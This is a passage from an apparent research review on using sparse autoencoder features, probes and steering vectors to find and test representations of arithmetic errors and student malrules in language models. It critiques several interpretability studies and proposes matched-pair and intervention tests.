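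The same malrule could therefore appear in all three groups. If a model subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every attempt at a problem, the problem counts as beyond the model. If it does so once and never corrects itself, the step is fatal. If it would correct the error in most continuations, the solution is a near miss.

The distinction is closer to the one between malrules and slips, since both concern whether an error recurs. But a malrule predicts the same wrong answer each time, whereas a model can fail every attempt in a different way. A researcher could check this by comparing the wrong answers from the continuations. If they all gave 243 for 305 − 142, the failure would look like a malrule.

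### SAE features and named kinds of error

A few studies use SAEs to look for features linked to kinds of error. In *Finding Sparse Autoencoder Representations Of Errors In CoT Prompting*, Theodorus, Swaytha and colleagues use SAE activations to investigate how specific units contribute to different types of error in models' written reasoning, such as logical inconsistencies, factual hallucinations and arithmetic mistakes. They describe this as an initial step in their abstract, which gives no sample size or measure of how well any unit separates the types. Even a perfect feature for arithmetic mistakes would not distinguish the error that produces 263 from the one that produces 243.

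*HalluSAE* (2026) links individual SAE features to specific kinds of hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). It uses SAEs with about 131,000 features. Two features in layers 27 and 28 are linked to answers that substitute one number for another, and two in layers 23 and 24 to answers that replace one person, place or other entity with another. The selected features were associated only with hallucinated cases and had clearly different activations on hallucinated and factual answers.

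These categories are more specific than right versus wrong, but they came from inspecting the answers on which the features were active. Someone who sees several wrong numbers together may label a feature "numerical substitution" when it responds to something narrower, such as dates. A stronger test would fix the categories first and then score the features on new answers. The label "numerical substitution" also doesn't identify where the wrong number came from, which a malrule explains.

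*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two labels for a step. "Correctness" is whether the step is valid, and "logicality" is whether it follows from the earlier steps, regardless of whether it is correct. A step could therefore be logical but wrong, as when a student chooses the right operation but miscalculates.

An ordinary SAE handles each token separately. The step-level version instead takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step as input, and encodes the current step as one sparse vector. Its decoder reconstructs the step from this vector and the earlier text. Because the decoder also receives the earlier text, the vector needs to contain only what the step adds. The researchers built one version from Qwen2.5-0.5B and another from Llama-3.2-1B, both very small models, and trained a three-layer classifier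 on the vectors. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder problems.

| Input to the classifier | Correctness, GSM8K | Correctness, MATH-500 | Logicality, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common label) | 70 | 71 | 55 |
| Token-level SAE, combined over the step | 74 | 87 | 67 |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 79 | 83 | 77 |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 81 | 86 | 72 |

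The step-level features are better than the token-level SAE at predicting logicality and at predicting correctness on the easier problems, but the token-level SAE is slightly better at predicting correctness on MATH-500. A program checked the numbers on GSM8K, while GPT-4o-mini judged both logicality and correctness on MATH-500, so some of the apparent success on MATH-500 may come from predicting patterns in GPT-4o-mini's judgments.

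Yang and colleagues infer that language models have at least partial information about whether a step is correct before they write it. The experiment does not show this, because the encoder reads the finished step. The researchers also trained the encoder for its new task, so its vectors may not match the original model's hidden states while that model solves a problem.

The study also does not identify a feature for incorrect or illogical steps, because its classifier combines all of the vector's entries. On GSM8K, between 16 and 29 percent of these entries were active on average, compared with about 0.1 percent of the features in the transcoders of Zhao and colleagues. Having so many active entries makes it harder to attribute a prediction to any one of them.

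### The missing comparison with student malrules

None of these studies tests features against documented student malrules. The misconception probes by Kavuri and colleagues come closest, but they use the whole hidden state rather than individual features, and they may have learned only which mistakes are likely on a given question.

Researchers could begin to fill this gap with the arithmetic data released by Zhao and colleagues, which contain about 1,900 wrong steps and the text of each solution. By comparing these steps with the original expression, a program could sort many of them into errors in the order of operations and errors in calculation. In 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the step 7 × 14 = 98 is correct arithmetic but multiplies before adding the last 7, while 7 × 21 = 137 follows the right order but gets the product wrong. Zhao and colleagues also released their transcoders, so others could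 test whether any feature separates the two groups on expressions with the same number of operations.

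## Testing whether a feature responds to wording instead of the error

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active when a model multiplies too early and inactive when it gets a product wrong. The feature could be responding to the order of operations or to a phrase that often appears in solutions where the order is wrong. Testing more solutions from the same source would not distinguish these possibilities, because the phrase would keep appearing.

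Researchers have studied this problem mostly in features that are supposed to represent reasoning. Models' written reasoning is full of stock phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", so a feature that responds only to these phrases can still separate reasoning from other text.

### Why a sparsity penalty can favour a cue word

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a mathematical reason to expect such features. It represents the hidden state on a piece of reasoning as

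h = a·v₁ + b·g.

Here v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue word such as "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b sets its strength.

Suppose an SAE already has the right direction for each of the k components and only has to choose the activations z. With a sparsity penalty of λ, the best choice is to shrink every component by λ/2 and set any component smaller than that to zero. The cue is a single component, so it keeps a − λ/2. The varied part consists of many components, each with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), and when k is large nearly all of them fall below the cutoff. The theorem limits how much of the varied part survives, measured by its expected squared length:

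E‖z₂, …, zₖ‖² ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, so the cue and the varied part start out equally strong and the cutoff is 0.25. The cue's activation is 0.75, which preserves 56 percent of its squared length. If the varied part covers 100 directions, its components have a typical size of 0.1, u is 2.5, and at most 1.4 percent survives. The paper proves a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

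The conclusion depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. The mathematics doesn't require v₁ to stand for a word. If a model used the same direction to mark every column that a student forgot to reduce, the SAE would keep that direction as easily as it keeps the one for "wait". The theorem therefore shows how a wording feature could displace a more meaningful one, but it cannot predict whether this happens with a malrule. The researchers call their theoretical model simplified and use it to motivate their experiments.

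### Inserting tokens and rewriting passages

The researchers set three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It should be much more active on reasoning than on other text, it should not respond to ordinary text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and it should stay active on reworded reasoning. They tested features in 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, reasoning dataset or feature-ranking method.

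In each configuration, the researchers compared 1,000 reasoning passages with 1,000 passages of general text, all cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They usually ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' means divided by the typical spread within each group, and kept the top 100.

They then found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them, often three, into general text. They tried eight ways of doing this and used the one with the largest effect. In the 14 main configurations, insertion raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the features by a d of at least 0.2, conventionally a small effect. The effect was large (0.8 or more) for 23 to 66 percent of the features. The paper's abstract gives the range of 45 to 90 percent for all 22 configurations, but with the results in its appendices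 the range is 43 to 96 percent.

This test shows that certain words are enough to raise a feature's activation, but not that the feature responds only to those words. In one configuration, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on real reasoning, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. All eight methods used tokens that the feature favours, so the experiment doesn't show how much unrelated tokens would have raised the activation.

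Gemini 3 Pro examined features that had passed the insertion test, up to 20 per configuration. It proposed a pattern that each feature might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning. It counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the highest activation seen on reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of a passage that had strongly activated the feature. It counted against the feature if the activation fell below 5 percent of the same maximum. None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any in the eight other configurations.

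The standard was very hard to meet because Gemini could write up to 50 counterexamples of each kind, stopping early once it had three successes of each. Even a feature that responded correctly to 90 percent of such texts would fail on about five of every 50, on average.

Some of the paraphrases also seem to have lost the reasoning. One feature was active on a passage that works out 63 × 400 by multiplying 63 by 4 and then by 100. Its apparent paraphrase says only that powers of ten and other shortcuts make large multiplications easier. A feature for reasoning could reasonably be inactive on the paraphrase. The same feature was active on a description of how to pack china by wrapping the plates separately and then cushioning the cups. The researchers count this as text without reasoning, although someone else might call it planning.

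### The case for reasoning features

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) argue that some SAE features do represent reasoning. They chose ten words that signal doubt or a change of course and are much more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in standard solutions to the same problems. They then ranked the features of a smaller DeepSeek model by how active they were within a few tokens of those words. From the top 200, they hand-picked 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

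Their argument rests on two experiments as well as the words. In the first, they amplified ten features. Seven generally improved results on three hard benchmarks, and most of those seven also made the model's reasoning longer. In the second, they looked for the 46 features in a model without reasoning training. An SAE trained on that model contained none of them, but 51 to 60 percent appeared after they trained the SAE further on the reasoning model and its kind of text.

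Both results could also come from features for wording. A model that writes "wait" more often will tend to reason longer, and may catch more mistakes as a result. An SAE trained on a model that seldom writes such words is unlikely to learn features for them. The gains were modest too. The largest, from 53.3 to 66.7 percent on a mathematics competition, amounts to four more problems out of 30. Galichin and colleagues chose nine of the ten features because those features did best on another of the three benchmarks, which probably inflates the gains on that benchmark.

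The falsification study included the same SAE but selected its own top 100 features instead of using the 46 that Galichin and colleagues had chosen. Insertion affected 59 to 77 percent of these features, and of the 40 the study examined further, none passed. The 46 features may be wording features, but the study did not test them as a group.

Three of the same researchers later studied a model that scores the steps of mathematical solutions. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked for features in this model that were more active on the output of reasoning models than on that of ordinary mathematical models. Of the 50 they found, 40 responded to spacing, special characters or punctuation. They conclude that the scoring model relies on style. The search method may explain part of this result. The two kinds of output differ in layout, so features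 for layout will separate them whether or not those features affect the scores. A researcher who took correct solutions from one model and wrong solutions from another could get the same result.

### Rewriting with the features fixed in advance

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, used a procedure that was fairer in one respect. They fixed the features and activation cutoffs first, then made one set of rewritten passages instead of writing more until a feature failed. They studied five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle). For each kind, they chose one feature per SAE and tested it on 100 held-out passages and two rewritten versions of each. The cue-free version kept the reasoning but removed its typical words, while the cue-only version kept such words without the reasoning.

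One study compared ordinary SAEs, which encode one token at a time, with SAEs that encode the average hidden state over a chunk of text. On cue-free passages about backtracking, the feature from one chunk-level SAE was active 66 percent of the time. The features from two token-level SAEs were active less than 5 percent of the time, about as often as the cutoff allowed on unrelated text.

The comparison is biased towards the chunk-level SAEs, because Wang and colleagues took words that activated the token-level features, removed them from the cue-free passages and put them into the cue-only ones. Their overall score averages the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it rejects. A feature that was always active, or never active, would score 50 percent. The two token-level SAEs scored 47 and 26 percent, and several versions of another chunk-level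 design scored 59 to 64 percent, only moderately better than 50.

The result for backtracking suggests that the choice of SAE affects whether a feature responds to the same idea in different wordings. Chunk-level SAEs may work less well for malrules, because a malrule can change a single digit, and averaging over dozens of tokens could hide that change.

### When the label and the source are the same

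Rewriting can remove a known cue, but a label may also coincide with the source of the text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They compared deduction, which draws a conclusion that must follow from the premises, induction, which generalises from examples, and abduction, which looks for the best explanation. For each mode, they took 250 questions from a single dataset, and they trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B. At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the mode with 100 percent accuracy.

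They then used regression to predict each hidden state from the question's dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. After they subtracted these predictions from the hidden states, a new probe was right about 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. They concluded that the original separation came entirely from the format of the tasks.

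The regression would have produced this result even if the model represented the three modes perfectly. The deductive questions all came from one dataset, the inductive questions from another, and the abductive questions from a third, so dataset and mode were the same variable. Suppose that along some direction, the hidden states average 6 on deductive questions, 2 on inductive ones and −1 on abductive ones. Regressing on the dataset subtracts each group's average, so all three groups average zero. When groups have the same average in every direction, the best-fitting probe of this kind gives the hidden states no weight and can only guess. This happens whether the original differences came from the mode of reasoning or from the layout of the questions.

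The experiment therefore shows that this design cannot distinguish mode from source, though the model may still represent mode. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove genuine information, and suggest removing only the effects of option count and response length, or comparing kinds of reasoning within one dataset. When they compared only the two datasets with four options per question, the probe remained almost perfect, so the number of options cannot explain the separation between those two. Differences in vocabulary, subject matter or mode still could.

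If each malrule in a dataset appears in only one template, there is no way to tell whether a feature responds to the malrule or to the template's wording. Regressing out the template would also remove the malrule's effect, and leaving it in would let a feature for the template be mistaken for a feature for the malrule. Using several malrules in each template, and each malrule in several templates, makes it possible to separate the two effects.

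Researchers in other fields often have to discard data to remove a confound. *Confounds in neuroimaging* discusses models that predict people's strength from brain data, where sex is a confound because men are stronger on average. Researchers can restrict the training data to men and women matched for strength, but this excludes many of the strongest and weakest people. A program that generates malrules can instead produce the missing combinations of wording and error.

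### Complete and incomplete solutions

Correct and wrong solutions can also differ in whether they are finished. Nagilla and colleagues found this in the high-reward and low-reward solutions they used to train an SAE. The high-reward solutions had a boxed answer more often, and their median length was 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the low-reward solutions. All of the high-reward solutions closed their reasoning section, but only 83 percent of the low-reward ones did.

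A classifier that used only the words and short phrases in each solution separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. Another reached 0.70 using only the solution's length and whether it had a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the groups differ mostly in completeness.

The text classifier still scored about 0.83 without digits and words related to the answer's format, so it must also have used other differences, perhaps in topic or vocabulary. The 0.70 figure also varied widely between rounds of cross-validation, with a reported spread of 0.20. These results support the more cautious conclusion that the SAE's separation is not evidence of anything beyond the text. The Qwen3 study of reasoning failures required its probes to beat a text baseline because of the same concern.

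Text baselines need more care with malrules because the error is in the text. A classifier that could do arithmetic would identify a written malrule perfectly, so even a good feature could not beat it. A useful baseline cannot do arithmetic, such as a classifier that only counts words. If that classifier can identify the malrule, the dataset contains a wording cue that the researcher has to remove.

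### Four tests for a malrule

A malrule is exact enough for a program to check whether a text contains it. Researchers can therefore build tests that separate the malrule from its usual wording and its wrong answer. This is harder to do for reasoning, because people don't agree on what counts as reasoning and can dispute whether a rewritten passage still contains it.

| Solution | Feature for the malrule | Feature for its usual wording | Feature for wrong answers |
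|---|---|---|---|
| Same malrule in a new template and new words | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Usual wording with correct steps | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Same wrong answer by another route | Inactive | Active if the wording is the same | Active |
| Malrule that happens to give the right answer | Active | Active | Inactive |

The new template tests whether the feature generalises. If a researcher found the feature on column subtractions that say "borrow 1", the new template could describe a shop that has 408 cans and sells 384. The working might be to trade a hundred for ten tens, take 8 tens from 10 to leave 2, and take 3 hundreds from 4 to leave 1, giving an answer of 124 cans. A feature for borrowing without reducing should be active from the step where 3 hundreds are taken from 4. Chen and colleagues' library has about five templates per malrule, and a language model could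 vary the wording further. A program should then check that each paraphrase keeps every digit of the malrule's working, to catch any like the one that lost its calculation.

For correct steps in the same words, the researcher can use 508 − 384. Its correct answer is 124, the same number that borrowing without reducing gives for 408 − 384. The written steps can match as well:

| Problem | Ones | Tens | Hundreds | Answer | Malrule? |
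|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 − 384 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 124 | Yes |
| 508 − 384 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 124 | No |
| 508 − 384 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 224 | Yes |
| 608 − 384 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 224 | No |

The first two solutions differ only in the first digit of the problem, so a feature that depends only on the working has the same value on both. The third solution rules out a feature that responds only to that digit, because 508 − 384 appears with both a correct and a wrong solution. The second and third solutions are identical until the hundreds column. A model that processes text from left to right has the same hidden states on both up to that point, so a feature can respond to the error only from there. A classifier that counts words should score about 0.5 on these examples. One that also counts digits might do slightly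 better, because this malrule's answers are always too large.

The third test keeps the wrong answer and changes how the student reached it. On 561 − 526, where the correct answer is 35, at least three routes lead to 45:

| Route | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing without reducing | 11 − 6 = 5 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Smaller digit from larger | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
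| Correct borrowing, then a slip | 11 − 6 = 5 | 5 − 2 = 4 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

A feature for borrowing without reducing should be active only on the first route, starting in the tens column. Both routes have 6 − 2 there, but it is a mistake only if the student has already borrowed from the 6.

If the text gives only the answer 45, the three solutions are identical and no feature can distinguish them. The researcher can add the same student's earlier answer to 305 − 142, which would be 263, 243 or 163 for the three routes respectively. If the feature is more active on 45 after 263 than after 243 or 163, it may track the student's procedure. The researcher should also check the feature's activation before the 45 appears, since it may have stayed active after the first error.

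Earlier answers also matter when a student who knows how to borrow forgets once to reduce the 6, because the working looks exactly like that of a student following the malrule. A feature that marks the faulty step should be active in both cases, while a feature that represents the student's consistent procedure should depend on the earlier answers. Before running the test, researchers should decide which kind of feature they claim to have found.

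The last test uses problems on which a malrule gives the right answer, which a researcher would normally remove from a dataset of errors. A student who rewrites |x − 2| as |x| − |2| is right when x is 10, but gets 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 5 when x is −3. A feature for the malrule should be active on both solutions, while a feature for wrong answers should be active only on the second. To rule out a feature for absolute values in general, the researcher should include solutions that evaluate |10 − 2| as |8|.

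Problems that require no borrowing, such as 489 − 384, need separate treatment because the faulty step never occurs. A feature for that step should be inactive. A feature for the student's incorrect procedure (the malrule) could be active, but only if earlier answers had revealed it.

### Scoring the tests

Researchers should choose the feature and its cutoff before they look at the test examples, as Wang and colleagues did. They should also report each test separately. A feature that is never active scores 100 percent on the two tests where the malrule is absent, and one that is always active scores 100 percent on the two where it is present. Matched pairs avoid this problem. Researchers can count how often the feature is more active on the solution with the malrule than on its partner, counting ties as half, so a feature that never changes scores 50 percent.

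Passing or failing may be the wrong way to describe some features. The falsification study's researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. For a malrule, a researcher can measure the two effects separately by varying the word "borrow" and the faulty step independently. In an invented example, a feature has these average activations:

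| | Correct step | Faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Without "borrow" | 0 | 3 |
| With "borrow" | 2 | 5 |

Suppose the word "borrow" adds 2 to a feature's activation and a faulty borrowing step adds 3, whether or not the other is present. An insertion test could classify this feature as token-driven, and a researcher might discard it even though it carries more information about the error than about the word. "Borrowing error feature" would still be a misleading name, because the feature is also active on correct solutions that mention borrowing.

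If every feature fails, the model may not have detected the error. The researcher can check by asking the model whether 124 is correct for 408 − 384 and for 508 − 384. If it answers both questions correctly, a probe trained on similar pairs can show whether the hidden states at the SAE's layer contain information that the SAE missed.

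## Testing whether a feature helps produce the error

A feature can pass every test on written solutions without helping to produce errors. To find out whether it helps, a researcher has to ablate or amplify it while the model works on a problem.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the feature is supposed to stand for borrowing without reducing the next column, and the problem is 408 − 384. After an intervention, the researcher compares the model's new answer with its old one and records one of four outcomes:

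- no change, if the answer is the same as before
- correct, if a wrong answer becomes 24
- predicted error, if the answer becomes 124
- other error, if the answer becomes anything else, such as 184 or 317

If the model normally answers 24, amplifying the feature should produce the predicted error. If the model normally answers 124, ablating the feature should correct the answer.

Counting only right and wrong answers would lose most of this information. The invented results below are for 100 borrowing problems that a model normally gets right.

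| What the researcher amplifies | No change | Predicted error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for borrowing without reducing | 30 | 62 | 8 |
| Feature for smaller-from-larger | 33 | 2 | 65 |
| Feature for French text | 91 | 1 | 8 |
| Random direction of the same size | 94 | 0 | 6 |

Intervening on either subtraction feature lowers accuracy by almost the same amount, and only the column for the predicted error shows that the two features do different things. The bottom two rows are controls that show how often the model would make errors if the researcher disturbed it in an irrelevant way.

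The choice of problems matters as much as the choice of features. If 408 − 384 were the only test problem, a feature that made the number 124 more likely would pass perfectly, and so would one that added 1 to the hundreds digit of any answer.

| Problem | Correct answer | Borrowing without reducing | Feature that favours 124 | Feature that adds 1 to the hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 − 384 | 24 | 124 | 124 | 124 |
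| 508 − 384 | 124 | 224 | 124 | 224 |
| 653 − 127 | 526 | 536 | 124 | 626 |
| 489 − 384 | 105 | 105 | 124 | 205 |

The last problem requires no borrowing, so steering with a feature for this malrule should not change its answer. Researchers should choose the steering strength using separate problems, because strong enough steering in any direction will cause arithmetic errors.

### Stricter controls than random directions

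Random directions are a weak control on their own. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the vector under test, so beating random directions shows only that the vector does more than an arbitrary push. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model to different degrees. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), which studied a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear), therefore scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount.

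The vector had an effect of 4.23 on their scale, while 95 percent of the random directions stayed below 2.35. They also built 320 directions from the same pairs of examples, but with the labels swapped in randomly chosen pairs. Of these, 95 percent stayed below 4.12, and four had a larger effect than the real vector. All four pointed in much the same direction as the real vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Swapping labels had not removed the original direction, so even a good vector may not clearly exceed this control. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses all three kinds of control: matching length, shuffling labels, and matching the disturbance to unrelated text.

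Malrules offer another control that is easier to interpret. A researcher can use the same method to build a second vector for the smaller-from-larger malrule. If the method works, the first vector should change the model's answer from 24 to 124, and the second should change it from 24 to 184.

### A multiplication feature at the wrong moment

Llama 3.1 8B answered 105 for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) because it multiplied too early, computing 7 × 14 = 98 before adding the last 7. In the attribution graph for that step, Zhao and colleagues found a highly active transcoder feature associated with multiplication. When they reran the solution up to that point and set the feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

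The feature helped produce this error, but it is probably not an error feature. Multiplying is part of the correct solution too, and the model only did it at the wrong time. A second case supports this reading, because there the model needed more multiplication rather than less. On −(5 + (4 × 9)), it correctly reached 41 but then wrote −1 − 41 = −42. When Zhao and colleagues amplified a multiplication feature, the model wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

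A researcher could test this directly with 7 × (5 + 9) + 7. The correct answer is 105, which requires multiplying before adding the last 7. Zeroing a feature for ignoring brackets should not change that answer. Zeroing an ordinary multiplication feature might make the model add first and get 147, so the change that corrected one expression would cause an error in the other.

The experiment is also limited because the feature is in the last layer, where it can affect only the model's choice of the next token. The faulty step began with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add", so zeroing the feature may only have made the word "Multiply" less likely. The feature would still be a cause of the error, but something in the earlier layers must have led the model to favour multiplication.

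Two successes are also very few. Zhao and colleagues call the interventions exploratory and do not present them as a general solution. They chose the cases as illustrations and give no success rate. If such an intervention corrected only 5 percent of wrong steps, by luck, someone who tried it on 40 steps would still have about a 60 percent chance of seeing two or more successes. The arithmetic data contain enough wrong steps to measure a success rate. A researcher could zero the multiplication feature on every premature multiplication, then do the same with other equally active features.

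### Removing a minus sign

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) came closer to such a count in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a study of sign errors, in which the model gets the arithmetic right but writes a plus where it needs a minus, or the reverse. One task was computing determinants. Qwen-2.5-72B gave 323 for the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix instead of 83 because of a single wrong sign. The other task was integration by parts, which uses the formula ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du. Each time the model applies the formula again, a new minus appears inside the previous step, and the model can write the wrong sign.

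The researchers replayed each model's solution up to the wrong sign, subtracted a single "sign direction" from the hidden state, and checked which sign the model then rated more likely. They had fixed their predictions before seeing the test cases, and 23 of 29 checks passed. On integration by parts, subtracting the direction corrected 13 of 14 errors in which Llama-3.3-70B wrongly wrote a minus sign. For Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small, it corrected between 24 and 70 percent of errors, depending on the model and task. Random directions of the same size and interventions at other layers had no such effect.

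There are only two signs, so changing a wrong sign always makes it right, and an "other error" is impossible. The informative control is therefore to apply the same intervention to correct solutions. In both models, it spoiled solutions in which a minus was correct. It left all 72 solutions with a correct plus unharmed in Llama, but damaged such solutions in Mistral-Small. Llama's direction therefore seems to mean "write a minus", whether or not the minus is a mistake, and is an ordinary part of the computation, like the multiplication feature.

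The study also suggests how an ordinary tendency can become a systematic error. In Qwen, two late layers push towards a minus sign whichever sign the model is writing. On determinants, a layer between them counters this push when the model goes on to write a plus. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Qwen makes an error when nothing counters this default. If so, the error comes from an uncorrected default, and no component represents it.

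The same intervention had almost no effect in Phi-4, although that model also determines the sign in its late layers. Agarwal and colleagues found that about 15 layers contribute to the sign, and that the chosen sign typically leads the other by 17.8 logits, which makes it more than 50 million times as probable. Changing one direction is not enough to reverse a gap that large, so an intervention that changes nothing doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant.

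### Steering varies from one problem to the next

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a negative result on carrying. The researchers took 73 problems that the models solved correctly and in which switching one carry would change a single digit, which let them predict the exact wrong answer. In 328 + 917 = 1245, for instance, removing the carry into the tens column would give 1235. They then steered the models along a direction from which a probe could read the carry. This did not make the models favor the predicted answer any more than steering by the same amount along three perpendicular directions did.

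The paper warns against concluding that the carry information has no effect, because the intervention changed only one token position and one layer. Wen and colleagues did change digits by steering along a carry direction, but only in the final layer, close to the output. The two results suggest that researchers can use a direction to detect a carry without being able to control it.

Even when steering works on average, it often fails on individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that did not. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering made the matching answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

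An average can hide such failures. If steering raises a score by 2 on two thirds of problems and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average is still a gain of 1. For a malrule, researchers should therefore report the four outcomes problem by problem, and separately for each template.

Braun and colleagues built each steering vector by averaging the differences between the hidden states for matching and non-matching answers. They also found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, which helps predict where it will work. In the longer *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that adding one fixed vector is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour.

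Researchers can make the same check for a malrule before they steer. They would take pairs of solutions that differ only in whether the student reduced the next column, and compute the difference in hidden states for each pair. If the differences for errors in the tens column point in a different direction from those for errors in the hundreds column, a single vector is unlikely to produce both kinds of error.

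*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines the prompts on which steering failed. In the most common type of failure, which accounted for 30 to 90 percent of failures depending on the setting, the hidden state already pointed away from the steering direction before steering. The paper's interpretation is that the model did not represent the concept for that prompt. In another 10 to 27 percent of failures, small disturbances had large and irregular effects. Some failures may therefore come from how the model understands a particular problem rather than from the quality of the vector. To see whether a procedure can work at all, researchers can first try it on a model trained to hold the misconception.

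### Signals that an answer is wrong

Some researchers have tried to correct errors without distinguishing between types. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to predict from hidden states whether a model's solution to a hard mathematics problem would be wrong. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems, and those for four other models reached 0.72 to 0.85. The model's stated confidence was much less useful, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

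In a smaller test, a probe on the hidden state after only the first step reached 0.79, while a classifier that read the text of that step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues see this gap as evidence that the model detects errors without revealing them. But the hidden state also contains information about the question, which the text classifier was not given. A fairer baseline would read both the question and the step.

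Much of the signal may reflect the difficulty of the problem. To check, the researchers generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong ones still received higher error scores, but only modestly. If the scores follow a bell curve, the differences reported for four models correspond to AUROCs of only about 0.54 to 0.69.

The researchers then tried to use the signal to improve accuracy. The table gives the percent accuracy before and after some of these attempts. The starting accuracy varies because the tests used different problem sets.

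| Attempt | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the probe's error direction | 53 → 55 | 60 → 61 |
| Reverse that direction and make it seven times as strong | 53 → 47 | 60 → 64 |
| Pick the best of 12 solutions by probe score | 60 → 62 | 70 → 70 |
| Ask the model to revise every solution | 60 → 57 | 70 → 67 |
| Replace hidden states with those from a correct solution | 65 → 35 | 33 → 33 |
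| Blend the two sets of hidden states equally | 65 → 0 | 33 → 7 |
| Subtract half of the error direction on the same problems | 65 → 65 | 33 → 47 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their results show that errors are hard to correct this way, but they are weak evidence that the signal has no effect on the model's reasoning.

Two of the approaches, choosing among finished solutions and asking for a revision, show whether the probe is useful but do not test causation, because they leave the error direction unchanged. Choosing by the probe's score did not help, possibly because the probe performed weakly on solutions to the same problem. Majority voting over the same 12 solutions raised the smaller model's accuracy to 75 percent.

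Yuan and colleagues consider replacing hidden states their strongest causal test, but the replacement changed far more than the error signal. A hidden state also contains the numbers, the wording and the model's place in the solution. Blending the states of two different solutions could easily produce nonsense, and an accuracy of zero suggests that it did. In the four-outcome test, these results would count as other errors, and they don't show that the error signal is inactive.

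Subtracting only the error direction is a more relevant test, and the larger model's accuracy rose from 33 to 47 percent when this was done. Those percentages would be consistent with a test of 15 problems, in which case the gain is two extra correct answers. That is too few to establish an effect, but it doesn't support the claim that there is none. A better test would also add the direction to solutions that were going well. If the model then made more errors than it did with control directions, the signal would have some influence, and the kinds of errors would show what it does.

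*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did find a direction that affects how models handle errors. The researchers planted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in models' reasoning. The models often carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion but then gave the correct final answer. The researchers' "critique vector" is the average difference between the hidden states in these final answers and those from runs without a planted mistake. Adding this vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with planted mistakes from 77 to nearly 90 percent, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 percent.

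The gains on ordinary problems were mostly small. The researchers also used the vector for the word "wrong" as a control, and it had no consistent effect. Random directions of equal size would have been a useful additional control. The critique vector is closely related to words such as "Wait" and "Nope", so it may work partly by making the model more likely to write them.

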